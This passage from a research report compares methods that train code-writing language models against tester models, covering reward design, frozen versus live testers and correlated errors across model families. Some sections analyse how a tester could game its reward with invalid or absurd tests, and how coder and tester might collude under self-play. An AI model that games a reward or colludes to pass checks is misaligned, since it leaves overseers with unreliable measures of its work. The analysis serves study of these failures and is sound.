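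Stage 2 accounts for part of the gain. Adding the model's own tests to a public test improved the choice among 16 programs by 0.87 percentage points after stage 1 alone and by 3.14 points after both stages.

Xu and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model for only one of the two jobs. The table gives its accuracy on TACO.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Best of 16 chosen by the model's own tests |
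|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63% | 5.78% |
| Code only | 11.16% | 11.92% |
| Tests only | 7.85% | 15.35% |
| TCS, both jobs | 12.31% | 20.52% |

Code training alone barely improved the model's ability to choose between programs, so testing needs its own reward. Using the tests-only model as a separate tester to choose among the TCS model's programs gave 18.79% accuracy, a little below the 20.52% that the TCS model achieved with its own tests. Separate weights weren't an advantage here. This may be because learning to code also improves testing, or because the TCS tester had trained on the same coder's mistakes.

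### New problems with opposed rewards

A reference solution doesn't rule out inputs that break the task's rules, such as [4, 4] in the earlier discussion of ACE. If the reference returns 0 for this input, a correct program that crashes on it will fail the test. Rewarding a tester more when programs fail encourages it to find such inputs. The TCS theory avoids the problem by assuming that every input is allowed.

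Similar trouble arises when a task has more than one correct answer. In an example from the Code-A1 paper, the task is to find every unique set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The task doesn't specify the order of the results, but the tests compare the program's whole list of results with the reference solution's. A correct program that lists the same results in another order would fail, and the tester would earn as much as for finding a real bug. A checker that ignores order would fix this case, but somebody has to notice that the task needs one.

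Opposed rewards can also encourage tests that are valid but too hard. If every program fails every test, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Code-A1 does little to discourage such tests, since its tester's reward rises with every failure. TCS also rewards a test that makes the program it was written for fail, whether or not other programs pass it, but this can't affect the coder because ground-truth tests grade its programs.

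The same Code-A1 example shows how a tester can fit its tests to the current coder's tendencies. The coder's program sometimes returned duplicate results, but it passed both the human-written tests and the untrained tester's tests. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

This is a clear success for white-box testing, but the new tests are narrow. All eight contain repeated numbers and use a target of zero. A program that always looked for sums of zero, whatever the target, could pass them all, though one of the human-written tests would catch it. The untrained tester also used only zero, so training didn't cause this gap. Training also gave the tester no incentive to vary the target, because the program being tested handled it correctly.

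Tests fitted to one model can still be useful for others. When Xu and colleagues used the 7B TCS model to choose among programs from stronger models, its tests helped more than the stronger models' own tests did. This suggests the TCS model had learned about common bugs as well as its own.

As the tester moves on to new bugs, old ones can return. The Mistake Book only partly prevents this. It keeps a count for each test, which goes up when a program fails and down when one passes, and it deletes the test when the count reaches zero. The paper's example Mistake Book includes counts of 10 and 12, which suggests that each of the eight programs can change the count. If so, the Mistake Book would soon delete the test for a bug that remains in only two of the eight programs, because the other six pass that test each time. Keeping a random sample of deleted tests would reduce this risk with modest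 overhead.

UTRL doesn't keep old tests. When its tester trains again, the discrimination reward depends only on the latest coder's programs, so the tester could lose the ability to catch mistakes that the coder no longer makes. The main run ends before the coder trains against the updated tester, so it doesn't show whether old bugs would come back. TCS also discards old programs from the tester's training data, but its coder has to pass the same ground-truth tests throughout.

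### What happens without a reference solution?

All three methods use a reference solution to decide which tests are valid, as Li and colleagues do in ATGen. Liang and colleagues point out that training the models against each other in UTRL doesn't remove the need for a reference. Removing only the reference would affect the methods differently.

In Code-A1, the tester could write a test that expects 99 as the second-largest value in [1, 2, 3]. No sensible program would pass, so the Mistake Book would keep the test indefinitely. As such tests accumulated, half of the coder's reward would approach zero for every program. A more believable mistake, such as expecting 4 for [4, 4, 1], would be worse because it would teach the coder to write program B.

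Without the reference, UTRL would be even easier to exploit. A program counts as caught if it fails a single test, so one absurd test per set would earn the full discrimination reward. The coder's reward would also be less reliable, because UTRL uses the reference to remove invalid tests before grading programs.

TCS's coder would keep its ground-truth tests, so its reward would remain sound. Its tester would fare worse, because stage 1 would have nothing to check outputs against and stage 2 would have no way to distinguish a real counterexample from a wrong test. Because the coder and tester share weights, this might also harm the coder somewhat.

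Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the reference with agreement among several programs, and Xu and colleagues propose a similar consistency check. This should work when most of the programs are correct. But if most are copies of program B, the majority answers will repeat B's mistake, and the tester can earn its reward by finding more inputs on which the correct programs disagree with B.

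## Does a tester from another model family make different mistakes?

If most of the coder's programs make the same mistake, a majority vote among them will repeat it. A tester from another developer might interpret the task correctly and write tests that expose the mistake. But it might also misinterpret the task and write tests that correct programs fail.

The benefit of a cross-family tester depends partly on how often it makes the same mistakes as the model writing the code. Software engineers debated a version of this question long before language models could write code.

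### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input, so the majority's output is far more reliable than any single version's.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they wouldn't filter out a common fault. Knight and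 Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already survived several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But some inputs made eight programs fail at once, and a statistical test rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

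Voting still reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions voting, so voting made failures about 17 times rarer. With independent failures, the rate for three versions would have been roughly 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, nearly 500 times lower than for one.

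Critics of Knight and Leveson, mainly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, argued that a stricter development process would have produced independent versions. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this, and that a later study of 20 programs, led by a NASA researcher, also rejected independence. They added that seemingly unrelated faults often caused failures on the same inputs, so two programs can fail together without containing the same bug. They also suspected that people who write test data tend to make the same errors as the programmers.

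Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million new inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The count was 419 within each of the three languages, so a single shared fault probably explains nearly all of these joint failures. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

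Changing the agent tool reduced this overlap a little. Each tool mostly ran one developer's models, so this is close to a comparison of model families. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same tool (65%), compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different tools (55%).

### How often would both models be wrong?

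Suppose the coder misreads 20% of tasks, and so does the tester. If their errors are independent, both misread 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of tasks. If the errors have a correlation of r, then

share of tasks that both misread = 0.04 + 0.16r

The 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8. When r is 0 the errors are independent, and when r is 1 the two models misread exactly the same tasks.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) is one source of realistic values for r. It compared 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on about 20,000 questions. The correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.

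| Coder and tester | r | Both misread the task | Only the tester misreads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 4% | 16% |
| Different families | 0.53 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Same family | 0.67 | 14.7% | 5.3% |

With these numbers, changing the family removes 2.2 percentage points of joint errors, only about a fifth of what independence would remove. But the tester still misreads 20% of tasks, so each task that leaves the third column moves to the fourth, where correct programs fail. A different tester that is no more accurate therefore exposes more of the coder's mistakes but also rejects more of its correct work, by the same amount.

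These correlations come from another field, so they illustrate the arithmetic but don't estimate what would happen with code. Bugaud defines families more narrowly than this report does, treating Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL as separate families. Ten of the 15 within-family pairs are between Qwen2.5-VL models, some of which were fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

Even a correlation measured on code would not show whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. This matters because a false accept requires the program's output to match the test's mistake. If the coder wrongly returns 5 for [5, 5, 3] and the tester wrongly expects 0, the faulty program fails, as it should.

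### Do different models give the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same option on multiple-choice questions when both were wrong. It used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349.

On the first leaderboard, HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the second, run by Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as making the same error.

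After adjusting for other characteristics, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13.5 points more of their joint errors. Better models make fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that other good models share a larger proportion of them.

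They also showed that grading other models against one model's answers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same company. A wrong answer marked correct in this way is the multiple-choice equivalent of a false accept.

A program can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a four-option question, so errors should match by chance less often in code. But there may be only one or two natural ways to misread a task. Overlooking "distinct", for example, leads to program B.

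In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated three-program votes among the rest. When all three programs came from one model, voting gave 27% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When they came from at least two models, it gave 44%. Changing the prompt or the programming language made much less difference.

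Several of the twelve models share a developer, so some of these mixed groups contained models from only one family. The study also measures only whether two programs fail on the same tests, not whether they give the same wrong output.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. This seems to conflict with the multiple-choice results from Kim and colleagues, in which more accurate models shared more of their errors. Part of the explanation may be that two programs can fail on different tests most of the time and still return the same wrong value when they fail together.

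The overlap score for failures rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits the problem allows. However, the score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which could account for much of the rise. The gap between same-model and different-model pairs also widened on edge cases, from 0.36 to 0.78. If the extra tests didn't cause that too, changing the model helps most on the inputs where a tester is most useful.

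### Reviews by a second model

A tester has to find mistakes in programs, which is closer to reviewing code than to writing it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors across ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google then reviewed the work.

Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found, divided by the number found by at least one. Repeat reviews by the same model overlapped by 52% to 62%. Claude's reviews overlapped with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 46%, and with those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash by 37%. The figure for Flash is probably lower partly because Flash is a weaker reviewer, and a reviewer that finds fewer errors will usually overlap less with a better one.

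One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer, which could explain the gain without any benefit from diversity. On the 29 pieces where the mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

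The results for code were less favourable to the outside reviewer. On F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct, Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 29.8% when both saw only the code. Showing GPT-5.4 the original request raised its score to 37.2%. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 was well ahead. These differences are only suggestive, because there were ten pieces of each type and nobody checked the automatic matching by hand.

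### Changing what the tester sees

A developer can also separate the tester from the coder without changing the model, by having it write the tests in a new conversation that doesn't include the program. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared this with changing the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web-style services and its own tests for them. Sion and April then measured how many of 46 planted faults different sets of tests caught, averaged over five runs.

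| Who wrote the tests | What the writer saw | Planted faults caught | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, while building the service | task, example tests and its own program | 85.1% | none |
| Claude in a new conversation | task only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Claude in a new conversation | task and program | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Claude in a new conversation | task first, program later | 95.4% | 126,000 |
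| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | task first, program later | 85.1% | 70,000 |

Starting afresh helped, but switching to GPT-5.5 removed the advantage. In the two-stage version, Claude caught 13 of the 46 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-5.5 caught none more often than Claude. A bug in the test software had discarded some valid tests, but fixing it didn't change the order.

Sion and April point out that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because the two models may also differ in ability. Effort differed too, since GPT-5.5 used a little over half as many tokens as the other model. Extra effort probably also explains some of the gain from starting afresh, because the new conversations were additional work.

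A more basic limitation is that Claude's own programs were correct in every run. The researchers or other models had introduced all the faults through edits. Because Claude had understood the tasks, there was no misreading for its tests to repeat or for a tester from another family to catch. The experiment measured how thorough each tester was, but it provides little evidence about cases where the program's author has misread the task, which is where a cross-family tester should help most.

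In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models attempt standard Python tasks and kept each model's hardest-to-detect faulty programs. Each model then wrote tests for its own mistakes. Tests written in a new conversation, from the task alone, caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation caught about 14%.

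The models seem to have copied the expected outputs from the faulty code. Tests written from the task alone caught the most faults, even though in many cases their inputs triggered faulty behaviour less often than the other tests' inputs did. Once a model saw its program, adding the task description hardly helped, and asking it to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

This seems to contradict Code-A1, where hiding the program from the tester made the coder worse. Code-A1's reference solution probably explains the difference. Seeing a faulty program can help a tester choose an input that exposes the fault, but it can also mislead the tester about the correct output. Code-A1 uses the reference solution to correct that output, so it keeps the benefit and avoids most of the harm. Without a reference solution, it seems safer for the tester to write its expected outputs before it sees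 any code.

A model that misreads a task the same way each time will repeat the mistake in its tests, even if it can't see the program it is testing. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) notes this limit of its own method, in which one model writes tests and code for industrial machines in separate conversations.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) suggests how bad this can be on larger projects. Four models wrote tests from a specification alone, and the researchers ran those tests on a correct human-written program and on incorrect programs for the same request.

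| Model that wrote the tests | Rejected the correct program | Rejected the wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 | 70% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 84% |

Tests from two of the four models rejected the correct program more often than the wrong ones, which is what would happen if a model's tests and program misread the specification in the same way. The comparison is rough because the right-hand column covers only the 7 to 20 projects on which the model itself had written a wrong program, and those projects may have the most confusing specifications. The results also don't include one model's tests run on another model's mistakes, so they can't show whether switching families would have helped.

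### Who wrote the tests, and who filtered them?

Some training sets come with tests that a model wrote in advance. If that model is from a different family than the coder, the stored tests serve as a frozen cross-family tester. But the model that filters the tests can matter as much as the one that writes them.

AceCoder, a dataset and training method that Zeng, Jiang and colleagues released in 2025, used tests from another model family but filtered them with a model from the coder's own family. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turned existing coding material into problems with about 20 tests each. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct then wrote a solution to each problem, and the researchers deleted every test that its solution failed. The coders they trained with reinforcement learning were smaller Qwen models.

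Suppose GPT-4o-mini had written the three tests for the second-largest-value task. The surviving tests would depend on which program the Qwen filter wrote.

| Filter's program | Tests kept | Programs that pass all of them |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 and 2 | A and D |
| B (ignores duplicates) | 1 and 3 | B |

Filtering works well when the filter is a correct program, because it removes the one wrong test. If program B is the filter, it removes the only test that would have caught B and keeps the one that rejects correct programs. That leaves Tests 1 and 3, the combination that eliminated every correct program in the earlier example of a coder training against a fixed tester.

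Whatever the original tests were like, every test that survives filtering agrees with the filter's program, so a coder that makes the filter's mistake will pass them all. On tasks the filter gets wrong, a test writer from another family therefore does not protect against this, and the risk depends on how often the coder and the filter err together. The AceCoder filter is much larger than the coders, so it presumably misreads fewer tasks, but a smaller Qwen model may well get those same tasks wrong.

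Filtering with a model from a third family would reduce this risk. Another option is to drop the whole task when the filter and the tests disagree a lot, instead of keeping only the tests that the filter passes. That would lose some hard tasks, which are probably the ones where the filter is most often wrong. EvolveCoder spreads the risk by filtering with programs from eight open models.

In KodCode, the 2025 collection that supplied Code-A1's training questions, GPT-4o wrote both the solution and the tests for each question, and the pair entered the dataset only if the solution passed the tests. Hard questions got up to ten attempts, which keeps more of them in the data but also raises the chance of accepting a solution and tests based on the same misreading of the question.

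When the coder is a Qwen model, KodCode at least uses a different model family for filtering. If GPT-4o misreads a task in both the solution and the tests, a correct Qwen program will fail, and an incorrect one will pass only if it contains the same mistake. The same applies to Code-A1, which removed invalid tests by checking them against reference solutions. Those solutions probably also came from GPT-4o, so the tests were checked against another model's interpretation of the task.

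### What a family name can hide

Models from different developers can have related training histories. Many models are trained on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, and can pick up its habits. For example, the Qwen coders in TCS had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. A DeepSeek tester would count as cross-family for them, but it might share more of their mistakes than a tester from a third developer.

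Such links aren't always public. Kim and colleagues found that, on HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Developers also train on much of the same public text and code, so all of their models can learn a mistake that is common in that material. Unclear tasks can cause failures too. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a specification that was unclear about how to measure an angle. A tester from another family might interpret an ambiguous task differently from the coder without being any more correct, and the coder would then be penalised for a reasonable interpretation.

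Measuring the overlap in mistakes is therefore better than inferring it from the models' names. The earlier staleness check would work here too. It runs the tester's tests on the coder's programs for problems that have trusted tests.

### A different tester or a stronger one?

The share of tasks that both the coder and the tester misread can't exceed the share that the tester misreads. In the worked example, a tester from another family misread 20% of tasks, and 12.5% of tasks were misread by both models. If a tester from the coder's own family misread only 10% of tasks, at most 10% would be misread by both, even if the coder misread every one of those tasks too. That tester would also wrongly reject fewer correct programs.

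The benefit of using a tester from another family can disappear if that tester is weaker. At the same correlation of 0.53, a cross-family tester that misread about 27% of tasks would share as many errors with the coder as a same-family tester that misread 20%. It would also reject many more correct programs, because it would misread tasks that the coder had read correctly in about 12% of all cases, compared with 5.3% for the same-family tester.

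In these experiments, using another model family mostly didn't improve overall results. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed differently from Claude but scored lower overall (24.0% against 28.6%), though the gap wasn't statistically significant. In the voting experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, mixed groups made better use of their differences, but single-model groups were right slightly more often (92% against 90%), perhaps because more of them came from strong models. UTRL's coder also did better with a trained tester from its own family than with GPT-4o's tests, though the use of a reference solution to remove invalid tests may explain part of the difference.

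If two testers are about equally accurate, the cross-family one is the better choice when false accepts are the main worry. If their accuracy differs, the more accurate one is usually better. However, even a stronger tester may still make a mistake that its entire family makes consistently. Adding some tests from another family would guard against this with modest overhead, provided that something other than the coder's own family decides which tests are valid.

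Researchers could separate the effect of using a different model family from the effect of using a stronger tester by having several models from several families write programs and tests for the same tasks. They would then run every model's tests on every model's wrong programs. After allowing for how many faults each tester catches overall and how easy each coder's faults are to catch, any remaining drop in faults caught when the tester and coder come from the same family would be the effect of shared mistakes.

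## How much difference does separation make in the comparisons reported so far?

In the most direct training comparison, giving the tester its own weights raised average coding scores by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points over shared-weights self-play. Training itself raised scores several times as much, and the two setups also differed in ways other than their weights. The larger differences between published runs seem to come from the quality of the tests and where the correct answers came from.

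### The training runs side by side

The last column gives the percentage-point change in average coding score relative to the score before training. Each paper uses its own benchmarks, so gains can't be ranked across papers.

| Training run | Coder | Tester | Shared weights? | Updated while the coder trains? | Same family? | Source of truth | Change in coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
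| Code-A1, self-play baseline | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, 3B, 7B | the coder itself | yes | yes | yes | reference solution | +4.7, +3.8, +2.0 |
| Code-A1, main run | the same three | second copy | no | yes | yes | reference solution | +5.7, +5.3, +2.4 |
| Code-A1, stored tests | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | untrained copy; trained tester | no | no | yes | probably the reference solution | +4.2; +5.5 |
| UTRL, main run | Qwen3-4B | second copy, trained first | no | no | yes | reference solution | about +8 |
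| UTRL, comparison run | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | no | no | no | none mentioned | under +5 |
| ATGen | Qwen2.5-3B | trained 7B tester | no | no | yes | reference solution, in the tester's training | more than with two weaker testers |
| CURE, main run | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B | the coder itself | yes | yes | yes | ground-truth tests | +4.3, +6.3 |
| CURE, label-free run | Qwen2.5-14B | ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | no | no | yes | ground-truth tests, in the tester's earlier training | similar to training on labelled tests |
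| CoVer | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B; Llama 8B | the coder itself | yes | yes | yes | ground-truth tests | +5.8, +7.1; +8.9 |
| TCS | 7B Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | the coder itself | yes | yes | yes | ground-truth tests and a reference solution | +9.7 |
| ACE | Qwen3-4B | same base model, separate add-on weights | partly | yes | yes | ground-truth tests | +5.0 |
| EvolveCoder | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4.1-mini | no | no | no | agreement among programs from eight models | +4.2 |
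| ZeroCoder, no labels | Qwen 1.5B, 4B, 7B | the coder itself | yes | yes | yes | agreement among its own programs and tests | between +0.4 and +5.1 |
| ZeroCoder, offline baseline | the same three | untrained copy | no | no | yes | none | −0.9, −0.8, −3.6 |
| ZeroCoder, online baseline | the same three | probably the coder itself | probably | probably, but with no reward for tests | yes | none | −1.4, −0.1, −1.8 |

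Whether a coder improved depended more on the source of truth than on any form of separation. Coders improved with either shared or separate weights, and with either frozen or updated testers. They got worse only in ZeroCoder's two baselines, where neither a reference nor a selection rule checked the tests.

The last column also can't show whether the tests weakened. In CoVer, TCS and CURE's main run, the generated tests didn't count towards the coder's reward. UTRL comes closest to measuring the tests themselves, because Lee and colleagues recorded how often the tester caught wrong programs before and after the coder trained.

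### Code-A1's main comparison

Wang and colleagues trained coders of three sizes in three ways: on the tests supplied with the questions, by self-play, and with Code-A1's separate tester. The scores are the percentage of correct programs, averaged over 32 samples per problem.

| Size | Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 63.42 | 60.87 | 29.34 | 51.21 |
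| 1.5B | supplied tests | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |
| 1.5B | self-play | 70.64 | 63.54 | 33.47 | 55.88 |
| 1.5B | Code-A1 | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 |
| 3B | none | 77.63 | 63.12 | 41.78 | 60.84 |
| 3B | supplied tests | 81.96 | 68.05 | 45.41 | 65.14 |
| 3B | self-play | 81.86 | 67.06 | 45.09 | 64.67 |
| 3B | Code-A1 | 83.52 | 69.07 | 45.85 | 66.15 |
| 7B | none | 83.69 | 71.95 | 49.41 | 68.35 |
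| 7B | supplied tests | 84.68 | 74.16 | 52.28 | 70.37 |
| 7B | self-play | 84.70 | 74.23 | 52.25 | 70.39 |
| 7B | Code-A1 | 85.21 | 74.50 | 52.46 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 beat self-play by an average of 1.07, 1.48 and 0.33 points at the three model sizes, and was ahead on eight of the nine individual benchmark scores. Self-play achieved 81%, 72% and 86% of Code-A1's improvement over the untrained model. At every size, its average was within half a point of the average from training on the supplied tests, so sharing weights did no visible harm.

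Collusion had little chance to occur in the baseline, because the tester couldn't see the program and a reference solution was used to correct the tests. The result therefore doesn't show that self-play is safe from collusion, or that separate weights prevent it.

The gap also reflects differences other than separate weights. Code-A1's tester sees the program, and it writes 64 sets of tests per question, while self-play writes eight. Code-A1 also trains two models' worth of weights, and its tester begins with supervised training that the paper doesn't mention for self-play. In the 1.5B ablations, removing either the tester's access to the program or the Mistake Book put Code-A1 behind self-play.

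The separate testers weren't clearly better at catching bugs either. When each tester sampled five tests, the self-play version had the higher mutation score at all three sizes: 28.9% against 26.4%, 50.9% against 49.6%, and 55.6% against 53.1%. With one test, the separate tester scored higher at 1.5B and 7B and lower at 3B. The separate testers did predict more outputs correctly, which put them 0.2 to 0.4 points ahead on the paper's combined score.

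Wang and colleagues also compare Code-A1 with CURE's models, and conclude that separating the two roles has "fundamental advantages" over using a single model. Their 7B coder averaged 70.72 and CURE's 14B coder 68.05. But Code-A1 started from a model already specialised in code, which averaged 68.35 before any Code-A1 training and so was already ahead of CURE's 14B coder. They warn that the different starting models confound the comparison, and for that reason I don't think it supports their conclusion.

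### Is a one-point gap more than chance?

Wang and colleagues report one training run per arrangement. Averaging 32 samples per problem removes much of the randomness in scoring, but a second training run could still produce a better or worse coder.

CoVer gives a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs, because Nunez and Najafirad trained two independent models at each size. Their average scores differed by 0.61 points at 7B and 0.35 at 14B, and their scores on one benchmark differed by 1.85. If the variation is the same at both sizes, these pairs imply a standard deviation of about 0.35 points for a single run and 0.5 for the difference between two runs.

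On that basis, Code-A1's advantage at 7B is well within what chance could produce, while the gaps at 1.5B and 3B are two and three standard deviations. But the standard deviation is estimated from only two pairs of runs, so it is very uncertain. With that uncertainty included, a single gap would have to be about 2.1 points to pass a conventional 95% test, and none of the three is that large. The average gap across the three sizes is 0.96 points and would have to be about 1.2 to pass.

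The yardstick from CoVer may not fit Code-A1 well, because CoVer trained for about three times as many steps and used different benchmarks. I suspect Code-A1 has a real but small advantage, because it came out ahead at all three sizes. If it had no advantage, it would still come out ahead at all three about one time in eight.

### Stored tests from a frozen tester

Wang and colleagues ran another experiment that is more informative about freezing. They generated a fixed set of tests with each of three versions of the 1.5B tester (one untrained, one with only supervised training, and one trained with Code-A1), then trained a fresh 1.5B coder on each set.

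| Source of the coder's tests | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained tester | 69.68 | 63.66 | 32.85 | 55.40 |
| Tester with supervised training | 71.49 | 64.24 | 32.93 | 56.22 |
| Tester trained by Code-A1 | 71.67 | 64.42 | 34.17 | 56.75 |
| Supplied tests | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |
| Live training with Code-A1 | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 |

Training the tester before freezing it added 1.35 points. Writing the tests live added only another 0.20, with gains on two benchmarks and a loss on MBPP+. Both differences could be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that a coder needs a tester that keeps changing.

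This comparison favours freezing, however. The trained tester had already spent a full run practising on an improving coder, so it had experience with the kinds of mistakes that the new coder would make later. A project starting from nothing has only an untrained tester to freeze, and would have to run the live training first to get the better one.

Even the untrained tester's tests produced 73% of the gain from live training, although only about 16% of its tests on a separate benchmark had the right expected output. If the stored tests had been that inaccurate, nearly every correct program would have failed some of them. The reference solution was therefore probably used to correct these tests too, but the paper doesn't say so.

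The paper's tables, including the ablations, give average scores between 55.00 and 56.95 for the nine trained versions of the 1.5B coder. The untrained model scored 51.21, so even the lowest-scoring version gained 3.79 points from training, about twice the 1.95-point gap between the lowest and highest scores.

Wang and colleagues also used their 3B testers to choose among 16 finished programs, this time without showing the tester the programs. Replacing the untrained tester with the trained one added 0.69 points when the untrained coder wrote the programs and 0.36 when the trained coder did. They argue that a better coder needs a better tester to reach its potential. These figures don't support that, since the gain was smaller with the trained coder, though both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

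### Why did one frozen tester succeed and another fail?

CURE and ZeroCoder report seemingly conflicting results for frozen testers. In CURE's label-free run, a coder trained on a frozen model's tests improved about as much as one trained on labelled tests. In ZeroCoder's offline baseline, three coders trained on stored tests from copies of themselves all got slightly worse.

The ZeroCoder losses are less certain than the averages suggest. Fan and colleagues count each of the three APPS difficulty levels separately and equally in the coding average, though two of them have only 60 problems each. After offline training, the 7B model solved five fewer introductory problems and eight fewer competition problems. Those 13 problems account for the whole 3.6-point fall, and the changes elsewhere nearly cancel out. The untrained model's competition score may also have been high by chance, because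 most of the trained versions scored lower on those problems, including ones that improved overall.

The failure to improve is harder to dismiss because the same three models gained 3.6, 5.0 and 8.5 points when trained on ground truth. They could have learned much more from better rewards.

Both experiments used a frozen tester and ran for 150 steps, so neither freezing alone nor the number of steps explains the disagreement. A step may not have covered the same number of problems in each, however.

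Tester strength is a more plausible reason. CURE's frozen tester was far more accurate than the coder it supervised, whereas ZeroCoder's testers were copies of their coders and had no such advantage. Some of ZeroCoder's testers wrote tests that were accurate but too easy for coders to learn much from. Before training, nearly all of Qwen3-4B's tests on LiveCodeBench had the right answer, yet the average test caught only 9.3% of the deliberately altered programs, perhaps because the model was copying the worked examples from the problem statements.

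The all-or-nothing reward in ZeroCoder's baselines probably matters too. About 78.5% of the tests from CURE's tester were correct. If it wrote 16 tests per problem with independent errors, a correct program would pass them all only about 2% of the time (0.785^16), so even this strong tester would have been nearly useless under ZeroCoder's rule. If the reward counted the tests passed, as CURE's main run does with its ground-truth tests, a correct program would pass 12 or 13 of the 16 on average and could outscore most incorrect programs.

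Code-A1's stored tests help distinguish between these explanations. Like ZeroCoder's, its untrained tester was weak and a frozen copy of the coder, but its coder gained 4.2 points, probably because a reference solution supplied the correct outputs. CURE's run suggests that a coder can train without a reference solution if the tester is strong, although Wang and colleagues had used ground-truth tests to train that tester. ZeroCoder's offline baseline had neither a reference solution nor a strong tester.

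This explanation draws on three papers with different tasks and models, so it needs a direct test. The simplest would be to train ZeroCoder's 7B coder on tests from CURE's frozen tester, once with the all-or-nothing reward and once with a reward that counts the tests passed. If only the second run improved, the reward rule would be the main cause.

### Did any study change only the tester's family?

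None of the training studies covered here changed only the tester's family. EvolveCoder and AceCoder use tests from OpenAI models to train Qwen coders, but neither has a matching run with a Qwen tester. Nunez and Najafirad repeated CoVer with Llama, but they used one Llama model as both tester and coder, so the two still came from the same family.

UTRL comes closer to isolating the effect of separation, but its Qwen and GPT-4o testers also differed in size, training and, apparently, whether their invalid tests were filtered out using a reference solution.

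Code-A1 may contain an unintended comparison of same-family and cross-family tests. Wang and colleagues describe the supplied tests as human-annotated, but their questions came from KodCode, where GPT-4o wrote the tests. Unless they replaced those tests, their "human" baseline is a Qwen coder trained on stored tests from another model family. It scored 56.23, compared with 56.22 for training on stored tests from the small Qwen tester that had supervised training.

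Family may still matter. GPT-4o is far larger than a 1.5B model, so its greater ability could hide or exaggerate any benefit of using a different family. The Qwen tester's supervised training also taught it to imitate the supplied tests. If GPT-4o did write them, the Qwen tester learned its testing habits from GPT-4o, which may be why the two scores are so close.

### An experiment that would measure the difference

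A better experiment would train the same coder under each arrangement, with the same tasks, reward rule and number of tests per program. Where the tester also learns, its reward would be the same too. Each comparison below would then change only one thing.

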